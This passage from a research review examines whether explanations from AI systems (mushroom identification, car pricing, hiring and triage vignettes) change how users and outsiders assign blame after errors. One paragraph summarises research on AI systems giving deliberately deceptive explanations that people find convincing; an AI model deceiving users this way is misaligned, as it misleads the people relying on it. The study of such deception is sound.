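We can't tell from perceived severity whether guilt creates the belief. If it does, participants who thought the poisoning was worse, and so blamed themselves more, should also have been more convinced that they could have noticed. But we would expect the correlation between severity and perceived ability to be only about .25 × .17, or .04. The observed correlation was .02, and an experiment of this size can't distinguish the two. *Investigators are human too* reports a similar pattern for patient safety incidents: people held the staff involved more responsible when the outcome was more severe, but did not consider the incident more avoidable.

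The same link exists after real harm. Davis, Lehman and colleagues (1996), in *Self-blame following a traumatic event*, studied people with spinal cord injuries and found that those who thought they could have avoided their accident blamed themselves more, even after accounting for how much they thought they had caused it. This makes it less likely that the mushroom correlation is an artefact of using an imagined story. However, these people were also looking back, so the same doubt remains about whether the belief led to the self-blame or the reverse.

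### The missing comparison

Mara and colleagues found a correlation of .17 between perceived ability and self-blame across all participants, but they do not report whether perceived ability differed between the four groups. Without that comparison, the correlation does not show whether explanations affect either one, because it could have arisen even if nobody had seen an explanation.

The overall effect might be small. If, for example, each step in perceived ability raises self-blame by a quarter of a point, and explanations raise perceived ability by half a step, self-blame would rise by about 0.12 points (a *d* of about 0.087). Detecting that with 80% power would take roughly 2 × (2.8/0.087)², or about 2,100 people in each group. If similar pictures raised self-blame by 0.34 points through perceived ability alone, they would have had to raise perceived ability by about 1.4 steps on a five-point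 scale. That would be a remarkably large change, so if the rise in self-blame was real, much of it probably came about in some other way.

It would be far easier to test whether explanations raise perceived ability. Even with 125 people in each group, the experiment had a better than 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a step, which is about half a standard deviation. The data are online, so anyone can compare the four averages.

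## Do people notice when an explanation is wrong or incoherent?

An explanation can make people blame themselves for missing a warning only if it contained a warning they could notice. Researchers have tested whether people notice such warnings by recording their decisions, such as whether they reject a wrong recommendation. These decisions don't measure blame, and in the mushroom experiments participants made them before reading about the poisoned friend.

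### Decisions in the mushroom experiments

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) report in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* that, in the first experiment, the group with explanations made more correct decisions and their trust in the app was closer to what was warranted. The researchers had expected people who knew more about mushrooms or AI to do better, but found no effect. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (2023) reports that visitors with explanations again made better decisions when the experiment was repeated at the arts festival. However, according to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, some of the earlier results on self-reported trust did not recur.

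People can make better decisions without noticing more errors. Suppose the app is right about six of ten mushrooms. A participant who accepts five of the right answers and rejects two of the four wrong ones makes seven correct decisions. If she also accepts the sixth right answer, she makes eight, but she still has rejected only two of the wrong ones.

The second experiment comes closer to testing whether people notice errors. While choosing the photographs, the team saw that some explanations were reassuring, because everything seemed to fit, and others raised doubts. They included both kinds because they expected reassuring explanations to help when the app was right and explanations that raised doubts to help when it was wrong.

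The results broadly fit this expectation. Humer and colleagues found that explanations seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. The similar pictures and the labelled heat maps stood out in these cases. Plain Grad-CAM heat maps were less useful than their popularity among researchers suggests.

The effects varied from one mushroom to the next, so the technique alone doesn't determine whether an explanation exposes an error. Similar pictures helped most overall, but they can also mislead. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which example-based explanations increased over-reliance. Retrieved pictures that look like the photograph make a wrong answer more believable.

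The researchers, who knew the correct species, also decided which explanations looked worrying. A participant who didn't know the species may have seen nothing odd in them.

### A death cap, a parasol and three explanations

Suppose Forestly classifies a death cap as a parasol mushroom. The similar pictures shown as the explanation all have brown, scaly caps, but the mushroom in the photograph has a smooth, greenish one, so the explanation is visibly bad. The user could notice the error by comparing the pictures with the mushroom in front of her. If her friend later fell ill, she could blame herself for missing that specific clue.

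Now suppose the photograph is poor, the retrieved pictures look much like it, and the heat map covers the cap and stem. The recommendation is just as wrong, but the explanation is convincing. The user could not have caught the error from the explanation, which if anything gave her a reason to stop checking. She might still have caught it another way, such as by checking a field guide or because the app gave a low percentage.

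Finally, suppose the mushroom really is a parasol and the app classifies it correctly, but the heat map highlights only the dead leaves around it. The explanation is bad even though the recommendation is right, so a user who treats the heat map as a warning will reject an edible mushroom.

How often right answers come with bad explanations also affects how much a bad explanation should worry her. Suppose the app classifies 100 mushrooms and gets 20 wrong. Ten of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones have an odd explanation. An odd explanation then raises the chance of an error from 20% to

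10 / (10 + 8) ≈ 56%

A convincing explanation lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 10 in 82, or about 12%, so some answers that look fine are still wrong. If half of the 80 right answers had odd explanations too, the chance of an error in an answer with an odd explanation would be 10 in 50. That is the same as the overall 20%, so an odd explanation would be no reason to doubt an answer more than any other.

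### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) tested how well people judge answers when the explanation supports the answer, whether or not the answer is right. The 136 participants each read eight short texts, each with a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the text, it was "Khagan", but the AI had answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The explanation highlighted words in the text, including "posthumously declared", which come just before the mention of the Yuan dynasty.

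Participants correctly judged 515 of the 544 right answers (95%) but only 283 of the 544 wrong ones (52%), even though they could check the answers against the text.

The comparison groups don't support blaming the explanations for this. Participants who saw no explanation did about as well as the others. For example, participants made 81 correct judgements out of 120 with explanations written by ChatGPT, compared with 87 out of 120 for the same questions without explanations. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant. Pafla and colleagues concede that their study was too small to find or exclude small effects. They cite a review that found only nine suitable experiments among hundreds, and no significant effect on performance when people received explanations in addition to the AI's answer. They note that an effect could be as small as a *d* of 0.07. Detecting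 that with 80% power would take about 3,200 people in each group.

Participants may still have sensed that something was wrong. They rated the explanations of wrong answers as worse and less helpful, and took longer over them. The explanation might have made them doubt the answer, or they might have found the mistake in the text and then rated the explanation lower for supporting it. The ratings don't show which happened, because participants gave them after judging the answer.

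Pafla and colleagues argue that good explanations create a dilemma, because more convincing explanations can more easily lead people to accept wrong answers. Participants who trusted the AI more performed worse (*r* = −.38), but half of the answers were wrong, so anyone inclined to distrust the AI had an advantage, whatever the explanation. The results for integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the answer, are more suggestive. Participants found highlights produced this way among the least helpful explanations, yet made more correct judgements with them (97 of 120) than with any other kind. Perhaps the unhelpful highlights made people check the text more carefully, but the difference could also be due to chance.

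The researchers also suspect a form of confirmation bias. People may consider an explanation good if it highlights the words they would have highlighted themselves. If so, an explanation will seem most convincing to someone who has made the same mistake as the AI, even though that person most needs a warning.

beSpacific's *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* summarises research on deliberately deceptive explanations of true and false claims. People found the explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning the reason given had no bearing on whether the claim was true. But neither a reflective thinking style nor their level of trust in AI reliably protected people from being deceived.

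### Bogus explanations

An explanation can sound sensible and have nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to people, and faithful if it reflects how the model works. Users can judge plausibility themselves, but they usually can't check faithfulness.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested "bogus" explanations, meaning ones that were plausible but not faithful. They asked 80 people to predict whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of "ABBA-cadabra", supposedly an AI trained on the artists' names, countries and lyrics, and could change their answers. The researchers had made half of these predictions wrong on purpose. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which the researchers created by picking a line of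 the lyrics at random and having ChatGPT write a justification around it.

Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. These numbers are too small to show that the explanations exposed the AI's weakness. The difference is 7.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about 25 points fewer switchers with explanations to 10 points more. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions (70% correct against 63%), so they may have had better reasons to keep their answers.

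The same group reported more trust in the AI. Their median score was −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 without explanations. Both groups distrusted the AI on balance, and only 31 people completed this questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues found no significant differences in willingness to switch or in how people saw the AI. If the pattern is real, an explanation can improve people's opinion of an AI without making them follow it more. Studies that measure only reported trust could then be misleading about how often people accept errors.

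Some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, which the AI could not have known from the lyrics. This was a clue that the explanations were bogus, but no participant pointed it out. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, most found them plausible, although five of these thought the AI had too little information to predict well. One person noticed that the explanations were plausible individually but contradicted each other. Someone who sees only one explanation, such as a person holding a single mushroom, cannot notice that kind of incoherence.

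### Right advice with the wrong reasons

Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations that contradicted correct advice. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, a task at which most people are beginners. One group had no help, and the others received always correct advice from the language model GPT-4o. Some saw only the advice, some also saw a correct explanation, and some saw an incorrect explanation that described features of another style. For example, the advice might correctly identify a building as Art Nouveau, while the explanation cited its symmetrical front, which is typical of Georgian houses.

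The incorrect explanations mentioned only features visible in the photograph, so looking at the building wasn't enough to catch the mistake. To check an explanation, participants could compare it with a description of each style, which they had read at the start and could reopen with a click. After classifying 12 buildings with help, everyone classified six more without it.

| Help during the main task | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
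|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The advice was always right, so anyone who received it and answered wrongly had not followed it. People with incorrect explanations went against the advice 14% of the time, compared with 12% for those who saw only the advice and 7.5% for those with correct explanations. The rate with incorrect explanations was significantly higher than with correct ones, but not significantly different from the rate with none. Explanations that contradicted the advice therefore did little to stop people from following it.

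What participants had learned by the end suggests that most did not notice the contradiction, rather than noticing it and trusting the advice anyway. When Spitzer and colleagues asked them to describe the three styles in their own words, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 55%, significantly lower than the 62% of those who had seen only the advice. Some of them had apparently learned the false features. However, the group with incorrect explanations also found the task somewhat more demanding than the group with correct ones did, so a few may have sensed a mismatch.

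This is a problem for the idea that incoherent explanations lead people to blame themselves. The researchers knew these explanations were incoherent, but many beginners probably did not. Similarly, a beginner using a mushroom app may see at once that a heat map covers the leaves, but she has to know something about mushrooms, or look it up, to tell that a feature belongs to the wrong species. The experiment does not show what she would do if the advice were also wrong, because participants never received wrong advice.

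### How closely do people read explanations?

Users also have to look at an explanation before they can notice that it is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to study trust on the assumption that participants would read the explanations in detail, but changed their plans when they found that many did not.

Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, based on a table of facts such as their grades and debts. They made an initial choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had counted towards it, shown as highlights in the table, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people.

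In one of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% failed to follow the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

These figures may exaggerate how careless people are. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well. They put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. A glance was often enough, since those who made their final choice within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds.

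Participants took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them, so an explanation would get the least attention when the person and the AI had made the same mistake. Poisonous lookalikes could easily cause this, since a death cap that the app identifies as edible may also look edible to the person holding it. In their Eurovision study, Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and the AI made mistakes on the same cases, and explanations did not improve trust, presumably because people could see no obvious flaws in them.

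Disagreeing with the AI made people look longer, but it didn't make them much better at telling good advice from bad. When the AI contradicted their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text explanations were the most persuasive, particularly for people with no experience of AI. With a text, these participants hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, switching 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Those with experience of AI switched 51% and 37% of the time. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance. Overall, 72% of final choices were correct, about the same as if participants had always followed the AI, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

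Someone who skips an explanation can't notice its faults, but she may later believe that she could have. If the pictures beside the death cap were visibly wrong and she never looked at them, she may blame herself for not looking, since a comparison would have taken only a few seconds. In the Path Model, not looking would affect judgments of both her obligation to prevent the harm and her capacity to prevent it. Someone who carefully read a convincing explanation would not have this reason to blame herself. People could therefore miss most faulty explanations and still blame themselves for missing them. To test this, researchers would have to show participants a faulty explanation, record whether they looked at it, tell them about the harm, and only then ask whether they could have noticed the error.

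## The car price experiment: understanding the AI and holding it responsible

Even an explanation that people barely check could change how they see the AI. If it makes the AI's reasoning seem clear, they may treat the AI as the one making the decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this idea with car prices in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In March 2025, 200 people judged online whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. After each judgement, they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with an explanation. Participants found the task hard, rating its difficulty 5.78 out of 7, and nobody told them how well they were doing.

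### Dividing a prediction among a car's features

The explanations came from SHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP gives each feature of a case, such as a car's mileage, a share of the prediction. These shares and a fixed starting value must add up exactly to the model's output (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

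Suppose a model gives the average car a 50% chance of being worth more than $15,000. One car is only three years old but has a high mileage. Going by age alone, the model would put the chance at 80%. Going by mileage alone, it would say 40%, and with both it says 60%. Age therefore adds 30 points if it comes first (from 50 to 80), but only 20 if it comes after mileage (from 40 to 60). SHAP takes the average over the possible orders:

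age: (30 + 20) / 2 = +25

mileage: (−10 − 20) / 2 = −15

The shares add up to the prediction, since 50 + 25 − 15 = 60. The user can see that the car's age raised the estimate and its mileage lowered it.

Even to predict a price from age alone, the model needs some value for the mileage. The software could fill in mileages from all cars or only from other three-year-old cars, and the shares would differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that this choice matters and that the mathematics behind SHAP doesn't settle it.

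The shares also add up when the prediction is wrong, for example if the car is really worth $12,000. To find the mistake, a user would have to realize that such high mileage should have counted for more.

### An AI that was wrong half the time

Matschak and colleagues trained their model on data from a US car sales website. It classified 98% of 1,000 test cars correctly, and its few errors were hard to spot. To study how people respond to bad advice, the researchers altered some of the input data until the model made clear errors, a technique from research on attacks that mislead AI systems. They set the model's accuracy in the experiment at 50%.

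The most important outcome here is a wrong switch, which the researchers call a "negative consultation". For example, a participant correctly judges that a car is worth less than $15,000, but changes her answer after the AI wrongly says it is worth more. In a right switch, she abandons a wrong first answer for the AI's correct one.

Participants rarely switched their answers. They averaged 1.0 wrong switches and 0.6 right ones over the 12 cars, and 53% never made a wrong switch. Switching therefore left them with about 0.4 fewer correct answers each, on average. This is partly due to the design, since an AI that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question does no better than chance.

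### From transparency to wrong switches

After the last car, participants rated on seven-point scales how clear the AI's reasoning was (perceived transparency), how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. They decided in advance which variables influence which, and used the model to estimate the strength of each link.

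| From | To | Coefficient | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Perceived transparency | 0.192 | .006 |
| Perceived transparency | Trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 | < .001 |
| Perceived transparency | Responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 | < .001 |
| Perceived transparency | Wrong switches | −0.255 | .045 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | Wrong switches | 0.265 | .019 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | Wrong switches | 0.327 | < .001 |

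The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations. If so, a participant whose responsibility rating was one standard deviation higher, with her other ratings the same, made 0.327 standard deviations more wrong switches, or about 0.45 of a switch.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Participants who found it more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and higher ratings of trust and responsibility were each associated with more wrong switches. But among participants with equal trust and responsibility ratings, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer wrong switches. Matschak and colleagues interpret this reduction as the intended benefit of explanations, and they conclude that increased trust and the shift of responsibility to the AI outweigh it.

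Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives its indirect effect. The route through responsibility comes to 0.664 × 0.327, or 0.217, and the route through trust to 0.211. Adding the direct link gives the total effect of perceived transparency on wrong switches:

0.217 + 0.211 − 0.255 = 0.173

This total is significant (*p* = .015), but it is the effect of perceived transparency, not of explanations. Explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, so their own effect by this route would be 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03. That is roughly one extra wrong switch for every 11 people who see explanations.

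Perceived transparency had almost the same total effect on right switches (0.174) as on wrong ones, although none of the separate links to right switches was significant. Matschak and colleagues see a paradox in how the separate links differ, because explanations seem to encourage harmful reliance without improving people's judgement about when to rely on the AI. The similar totals suggest a simpler interpretation, that people who found the AI clear changed their answers more often, whether the AI was right or wrong.

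### What the random assignment shows

The researchers randomised only the explanations. Comparing the two groups directly is therefore the safest way to find out what explanations did. The paper reports how strongly seeing explanations correlated with each measure, and from these correlations we can work out the approximate differences between the groups:

| Measure | Correlation with seeing explanations | Approximate difference with explanations | Approximate *p* |
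|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | .230 | 0.81 points higher | .001 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | .097 | 0.31 points higher | .17 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | .100 | 0.32 points higher | .16 |
| Wrong switches | .105 | 0.29 more | .14 |
| Right switches | .039 | 0.08 more | .58 |

Only the difference in perceived transparency is significant. Participants who saw explanations had clearly noticed them, since they agreed more than the others that they had plenty of explanatory information (4.24 against 2.86 out of 7). But they rated the AI's transparency at only about 3.9, just below the midpoint.

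For responsibility, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 points lower with explanations to about 0.8 points higher. The comparison had 80% power only for effects of about *d* = 0.40 or larger, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers calculated that they needed 153 people, but that calculation was for estimating the links in their model and assumed a medium-sized effect. This experiment doesn't establish that explanations lead people to hold an AI more responsible, though they may well do so.

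### The order of events

The researchers assumed the direction of every link in the model after the first. Participants gave all three ratings together, after they had finished switching their answers. Someone who had changed several answers to match the AI's could reasonably say afterwards that the outcome was largely due to the AI. Switching would then have raised her rating of the AI's responsibility, and the last arrow in the model would point the wrong way.

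Because participants didn't know which switches were right, one might then expect responsibility to correlate equally with right and wrong ones. It correlated with both, though more strongly with wrong switches (.32) than with right ones (.19). A rough test gives a *p* of about .09 for the difference, so it could be due to chance. In the full model, only the link to wrong switches is significant, but this doesn't show that the two links differ.

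Personality could also explain the pattern. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 people to tell food facts from myths and linked reliance on AI to "buckpassing", a tendency to leave decisions to others. Someone with this tendency might both follow the car price AI and hold it responsible, with or without an explanation. Matschak and colleagues controlled for age, gender, knowledge of AI and experience with it, but not for buckpassing.

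The apparent benefit of transparency is especially fragile. Perceived transparency by itself correlated positively with wrong switches (.14). The link turns negative only when the model holds trust and responsibility constant, and those ratings overlap heavily with transparency (correlations of .77 and .63). Few people find an AI very clear but incompetent and not responsible, so the estimate depends on unusual combinations of answers. The negative link remained when the researchers used a regression designed for counts (*p* = .014), but that analysis makes the same assumption about the order.

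The researchers also tried a version in which trust and responsibility influence each other. Their own model fitted better, but by only 1.3 points on the BIC, a measure of fit that adjusts for complexity. By a common convention, a difference below 2 is hardly worth mentioning. Neither this version nor the other alternative they describe includes an effect of switching on the ratings.

### Does more responsibility for the AI mean less for the user?

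Matschak and colleagues define attribution of responsibility as assigning it to the AI "rather than to oneself or other actors". But the four statements in their questionnaire are all about the AI: that the task outcome is its responsibility "(contribution)", that the outcome is largely due to its estimation, that the outcome is strongly related to it, and that it should get credit for most of what was accomplished. The questionnaire therefore doesn't measure how responsible participants thought they were, or how they divided responsibility between the AI, themselves and others.

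Two of the statements do suggest that responsibility is divided between the AI and other people. If most of the credit goes to the AI, less than half is left for anyone else. But a participant can agree that the outcome is strongly related to the AI and still feel fully responsible for her final answer. Participants didn't assign the AI much responsibility anyway. Their average rating was 3.34, below the midpoint of the scale.

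Three of the statements come from *The impact of human-AI collaboration types on consumer evaluation and usage intention* (Yue and Li, 2023). In that experiment, 169 people imagined submitting a text that ChatGPT had either written or only revised, and learned that their superiors had approved or rejected it. People who held ChatGPT more responsible thought better of it after an approval and worse after a rejection, so the same statements can measure credit or blame, depending on the outcome. The participants in the car price experiment never learned the outcome, so we can't tell from their ratings whom they would have blamed for a bad one.

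*Understanding the AI responsibility gap*, a doctoral dissertation by Kares (2025), examines users' own sense of responsibility. From three studies, Kares concludes that this sense depends on how much control people think they have, how actively they engage with the AI's output and how much they trust it. The third study experimentally varied the system's trustworthiness, which gives firmer evidence than asking people how much they trust it. If trust changes how responsible people feel, the separate routes through trust and responsibility in the car price model may be one route.

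### Does feeling responsible make people check?

A psychological argument links holding the AI responsible to wrong switches. People examine the evidence more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision. If they see the AI as responsible, they have less reason to make that effort and will follow its advice more readily.

*Check the box!* tested part of this argument by telling people that they were responsible. In the study, 93 people, mostly students, played HR professionals and used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. One group read that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Another group read that similar systems make errors. Only the warning about errors led people to check more than a control group did. But with only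 about 31 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of telling people they were responsible.

Studies of pilots and flight simulations suggest that being told one is accountable differs from feeling accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance, although pilots who reported feeling accountable behaved differently. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so these findings have the same weakness as the car price model. *Check the box!* also cites some experimental support, an earlier flight simulation in which making people responsible for their accuracy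 or overall performance reduced the bias.

Matschak and colleagues suggest showing users a message such as "Final decision authority remains with you", which is close to the instruction that failed in the hiring experiment. They also suggest telling users about the known limits of explanations, and the success of the error warning gives that idea more support. Another suggestion is to have users record their own judgement before they see the explanation, but participants in the car price experiment already did this, and many still made wrong switches.

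### The difference from the mushroom experiments

In the mushroom experiments, people who saw explanations blamed the AI slightly less (*d* of about 0.17 across the two experiments). In the car price experiment, people who saw explanations held the AI slightly more responsible (*d* of about 0.20). The gap between these estimates is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Nobody planned this comparison, though, and the experiments differ in many ways.

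The most important difference may be that the mushroom participants were judging responsibility for a friend's poisoning, while the car price participants knew of no harm and were asked, in effect, how much of the result came from the AI. An explanation that breaks an estimate down into age and mileage makes it easier to see the estimate as the AI's work. But blame after harm depends partly on who could have prevented it, and after a loss the same explanation could show what the buyer overlooked.

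Suppose a buyer pays $15,000 for a car because the AI's estimate is higher, and the explanation shows that mileage hardly affected that estimate. That day, she might say that the valuation was the AI's. A month later, a mechanic tells her that the engine is worn out and the car is worth $9,000. She remembers the high mileage on the odometer and blames herself for ignoring it. She can still attribute the valuation to the AI while blaming herself for relying on it. To test whether people's judgements change this way, researchers would have to ask the same participants about both the AI and themselves, before and after revealing the outcome.

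## How outsiders blame the person who used an explainable AI

Suppose the car buyer had been buying for her employer. A colleague later hears about the worn-out engine and looks up the AI's explanation, which shows that mileage hardly affected the estimate. He may blame her more than she blames herself, because he knows what went wrong before he reads it and can take as long as he likes to find the flaw, whereas she may have glanced at it for a few seconds. If he never looks up the explanation, he has to guess whether it would have warned or reassured her.

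Outsiders have no guilt to relieve, so they don't need the excuse that nobody could have checked the AI. If explanations change how much outsiders blame a user, the more likely reason is that they think the user could have noticed the error or had a duty to look for it.

### A rejected job applicant

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. Participants read a vignette about an AI system's decision and rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its user deserved.

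The participants in the first study were 209 US residents recruited online. They read about Taylor, a recent graduate who applies for a job at Systemy, a local technology firm that uses an AI system to decide whom to hire. The AI rejects her. In one version, the rejection email gives no reason. In another, it explains that she doesn't have the necessary experience. In the third, it reads "Our hiring AI system has decided this because you are a woman."

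Average blame, on a scale from 0 ("no blame at all") to 6 ("extreme blame"), was as follows:

| Explanation in the email | Participants | Blame on the AI | Blame on the developer | Blame on Systemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| Lack of experience | 68 | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| Applicant is a woman | 72 | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |

The plain explanation made almost no difference to how much participants blamed Systemy, and it had no significant effect on how much they blamed the AI or the developer. Participants had noticed the explanation, since they agreed more than the first group that the AI had explained its decision.

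However, the "user" in this study is a company, Systemy, and its AI makes the decision itself, without an employee choosing to accept a recommendation. The explanation goes to Taylor, the person affected by the decision, and the vignette doesn't mention whether any employee saw it before the email went out. The study therefore tests whether people assign more blame to a company whose AI gives reasons, not whether they blame someone for overlooking a bad reason.

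The plain explanation also contained no obvious fault. The Path Model doesn't predict more blame in this case, because a sensible reason gives outsiders no grounds to think that Systemy should have caught a mistake. The result is instead evidence against the broader claim that people more readily hold humans responsible for an AI's decisions when the AI explains them.

### How small an effect can the three studies exclude?

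Lima and colleagues sized the first study to detect a medium effect (*d* = 0.5). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in blame on Systemy, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from 0.76 points lower with the plain explanation to 0.73 points higher. This range includes effects larger than any in the mushroom experiments.

In the second study, 406 participants read about a hospital that uses an AI system to assess emergency patients. Taylor arrives after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, which are common symptoms of a heart attack. The AI classifies her as non-critical. Depending on the version, it gives no reason, cites her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cites the fact that she is a woman. After eight hours, either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies. The third study, with 538 participants, added versions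 in which the patient is African American or has symptoms of kidney failure.

Combining the published averages from all three studies, weighted by their precision, gives a rough estimate of *d* = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.11) for the effect of a plain explanation on how much people blame the user. This compares about 780 people with and without a plain explanation, so a sizeable effect in either direction is unlikely, at least for organisations that let an AI decide.

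The pattern of blame on the AI resembles that in the mushroom experiments. In the first two studies, outsiders blamed the AI nearly 0.6 points less with a plain explanation, a *d* of about 0.27. Neither drop was significant, and in the third and largest study, blame was 0.14 points higher with a plain explanation. Across all three studies, the estimated *d* is −0.11, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.03. Plain explanations may slightly reduce outsiders' blame on an AI, but the evidence is weak.

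*The blame game*, a master's thesis (Schneider, 2023), comes closer to the situation of someone acting on a recommendation. It studied business decisions that a manager makes jointly with an AI system, which was either explainable or a black box. People blamed the manager more than the AI, and neither the type of AI nor whether the decision succeeded made a significant difference. In the hospital studies, by contrast, participants blamed the hospital about 0.8 points more if the patient died. The thesis result is a further hint that explainability alone changes little, but it carries less weight than the larger published studies.

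### A visible fault or an unfair decision?

The discriminatory explanation had a much larger effect in the hiring study. Compared with no explanation, it raised blame on Systemy by 1.16 points and on the developer by 1.74, but hardly changed blame on the AI.

This could support the idea that a visible fault makes the user answerable. Anyone at Systemy who read the email would have known at once that something was wrong. The company could have stopped the email, and participants may have blamed it for not doing so.

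But the explanation also changed what the company had done wrong. Rejecting an applicant because she is a woman violates a norm and is illegal for US employers, whereas rejecting her for lack of experience breaks no norm. In the Path Model, blame starts when someone detects a norm violation, so the explanation could have raised blame at that first step, before participants considered whether Systemy could have noticed an error. Participants saw the decision as far less fair with this explanation, and the version of the email accounted for about a third of the variation in their fairness ratings. Because the same sentence revealed both the fault and the unfairness, the hiring study can't separate their effects.

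The hospital studies offer some help. The table shows how far the discriminatory explanation raised or lowered blame, compared with no explanation:

| Study | AI | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | −0.07 | +1.74 | +1.16 |
| Hospital, second study | +0.10 | +0.70 | +0.32 |
| Hospital, third study | +0.13 | +1.00 | +0.28 |

All three increases for developers were significant. For users, only the increase in the hiring study was significant. In the second study, however, participants blamed the hospital significantly more with the discriminatory explanation than with the plain one.

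The discriminatory explanation added more blame for the developer than for the hospital. If people blamed users for missing a visible fault, we would expect a large increase for the hospital, because Taylor waited for eight hours and staff had plenty of time to see that the AI had ranked her by her sex and to move her up the queue. The developer was not there to do so. The result makes sense if participants were reacting to who had built an unfair system. Lima and colleagues similarly suggest that people judge developers by what they control, such as how the system reasons, and users by the harm that follows from deploying it.

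This evidence isn't decisive. Participants already blamed the hospital heavily when the AI gave no explanation, rating its blame at about 4.7 out of 6, so the rating had less room to rise. They may also have assumed that nobody on the ward reads an AI's reasons.

In the hospital vignettes, the plain explanation was that the AI put Taylor among the non-critical patients because she had no pre-existing conditions, which ignores three days of warning symptoms. Someone who recognises the symptoms would find this explanation incoherent but not discriminatory. It didn't raise blame on the hospital. Compared with no explanation, blame was 0.20 points lower in the second study and 0.04 points higher in the third. However, many participants may not have recognised the symptoms or seen anything wrong with the reason, and the questionnaire had no question about this.

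An explanation with a plain factual mistake would better distinguish the two accounts. The email could, for example, reject Taylor for not knowing a programming language listed on her CV. Some participants could read that a Systemy employee checked the AI's reason before sending the email, and others could read that it was sent automatically. If people blame the company for overlooking a visible fault, they should blame it more when an employee saw the reason. Lima and colleagues' vignettes do not vary who saw the explanation. Their finding about discrimination is therefore good evidence that outsiders react to unfairness, but only weak evidence that they react to a missed warning.

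### Obligation without capacity

Lima and colleagues measured obligation by asking how responsible each party was for ensuring that the decision was correct. In the hiring study, the average ratings were 4.10 for the developer, 4.03 for Systemy and 2.66 for the AI, and no version of the email changed them significantly. The hospital studies found at most small effects. Learning that an AI gives reasons therefore doesn't seem to make outsiders think its user has a much greater duty to check it.

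They did not ask whether the user could have caught the mistake. Their closest questions were whether the AI could have made a different decision and, in the third study, how much control the developer had over the decision. A question about the user can be simple. In a study of partly automated cars by Beckers and colleagues, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the driver could take control and deal with the situation successfully, and separately how responsible she was for the accident. They also rated how aware of the situation she would be. Asking the same questions about Systemy would show whether the discriminatory explanation made participants think the company could have stepped in.

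### Why the AI escaped extra blame

People don't blame an AI more when it rejects a woman for being a woman than when it gives no reason. Lima and colleagues suggest this is because people think machines lack the mental capacities needed for prejudice, and so attribute fewer discriminatory motives to them.

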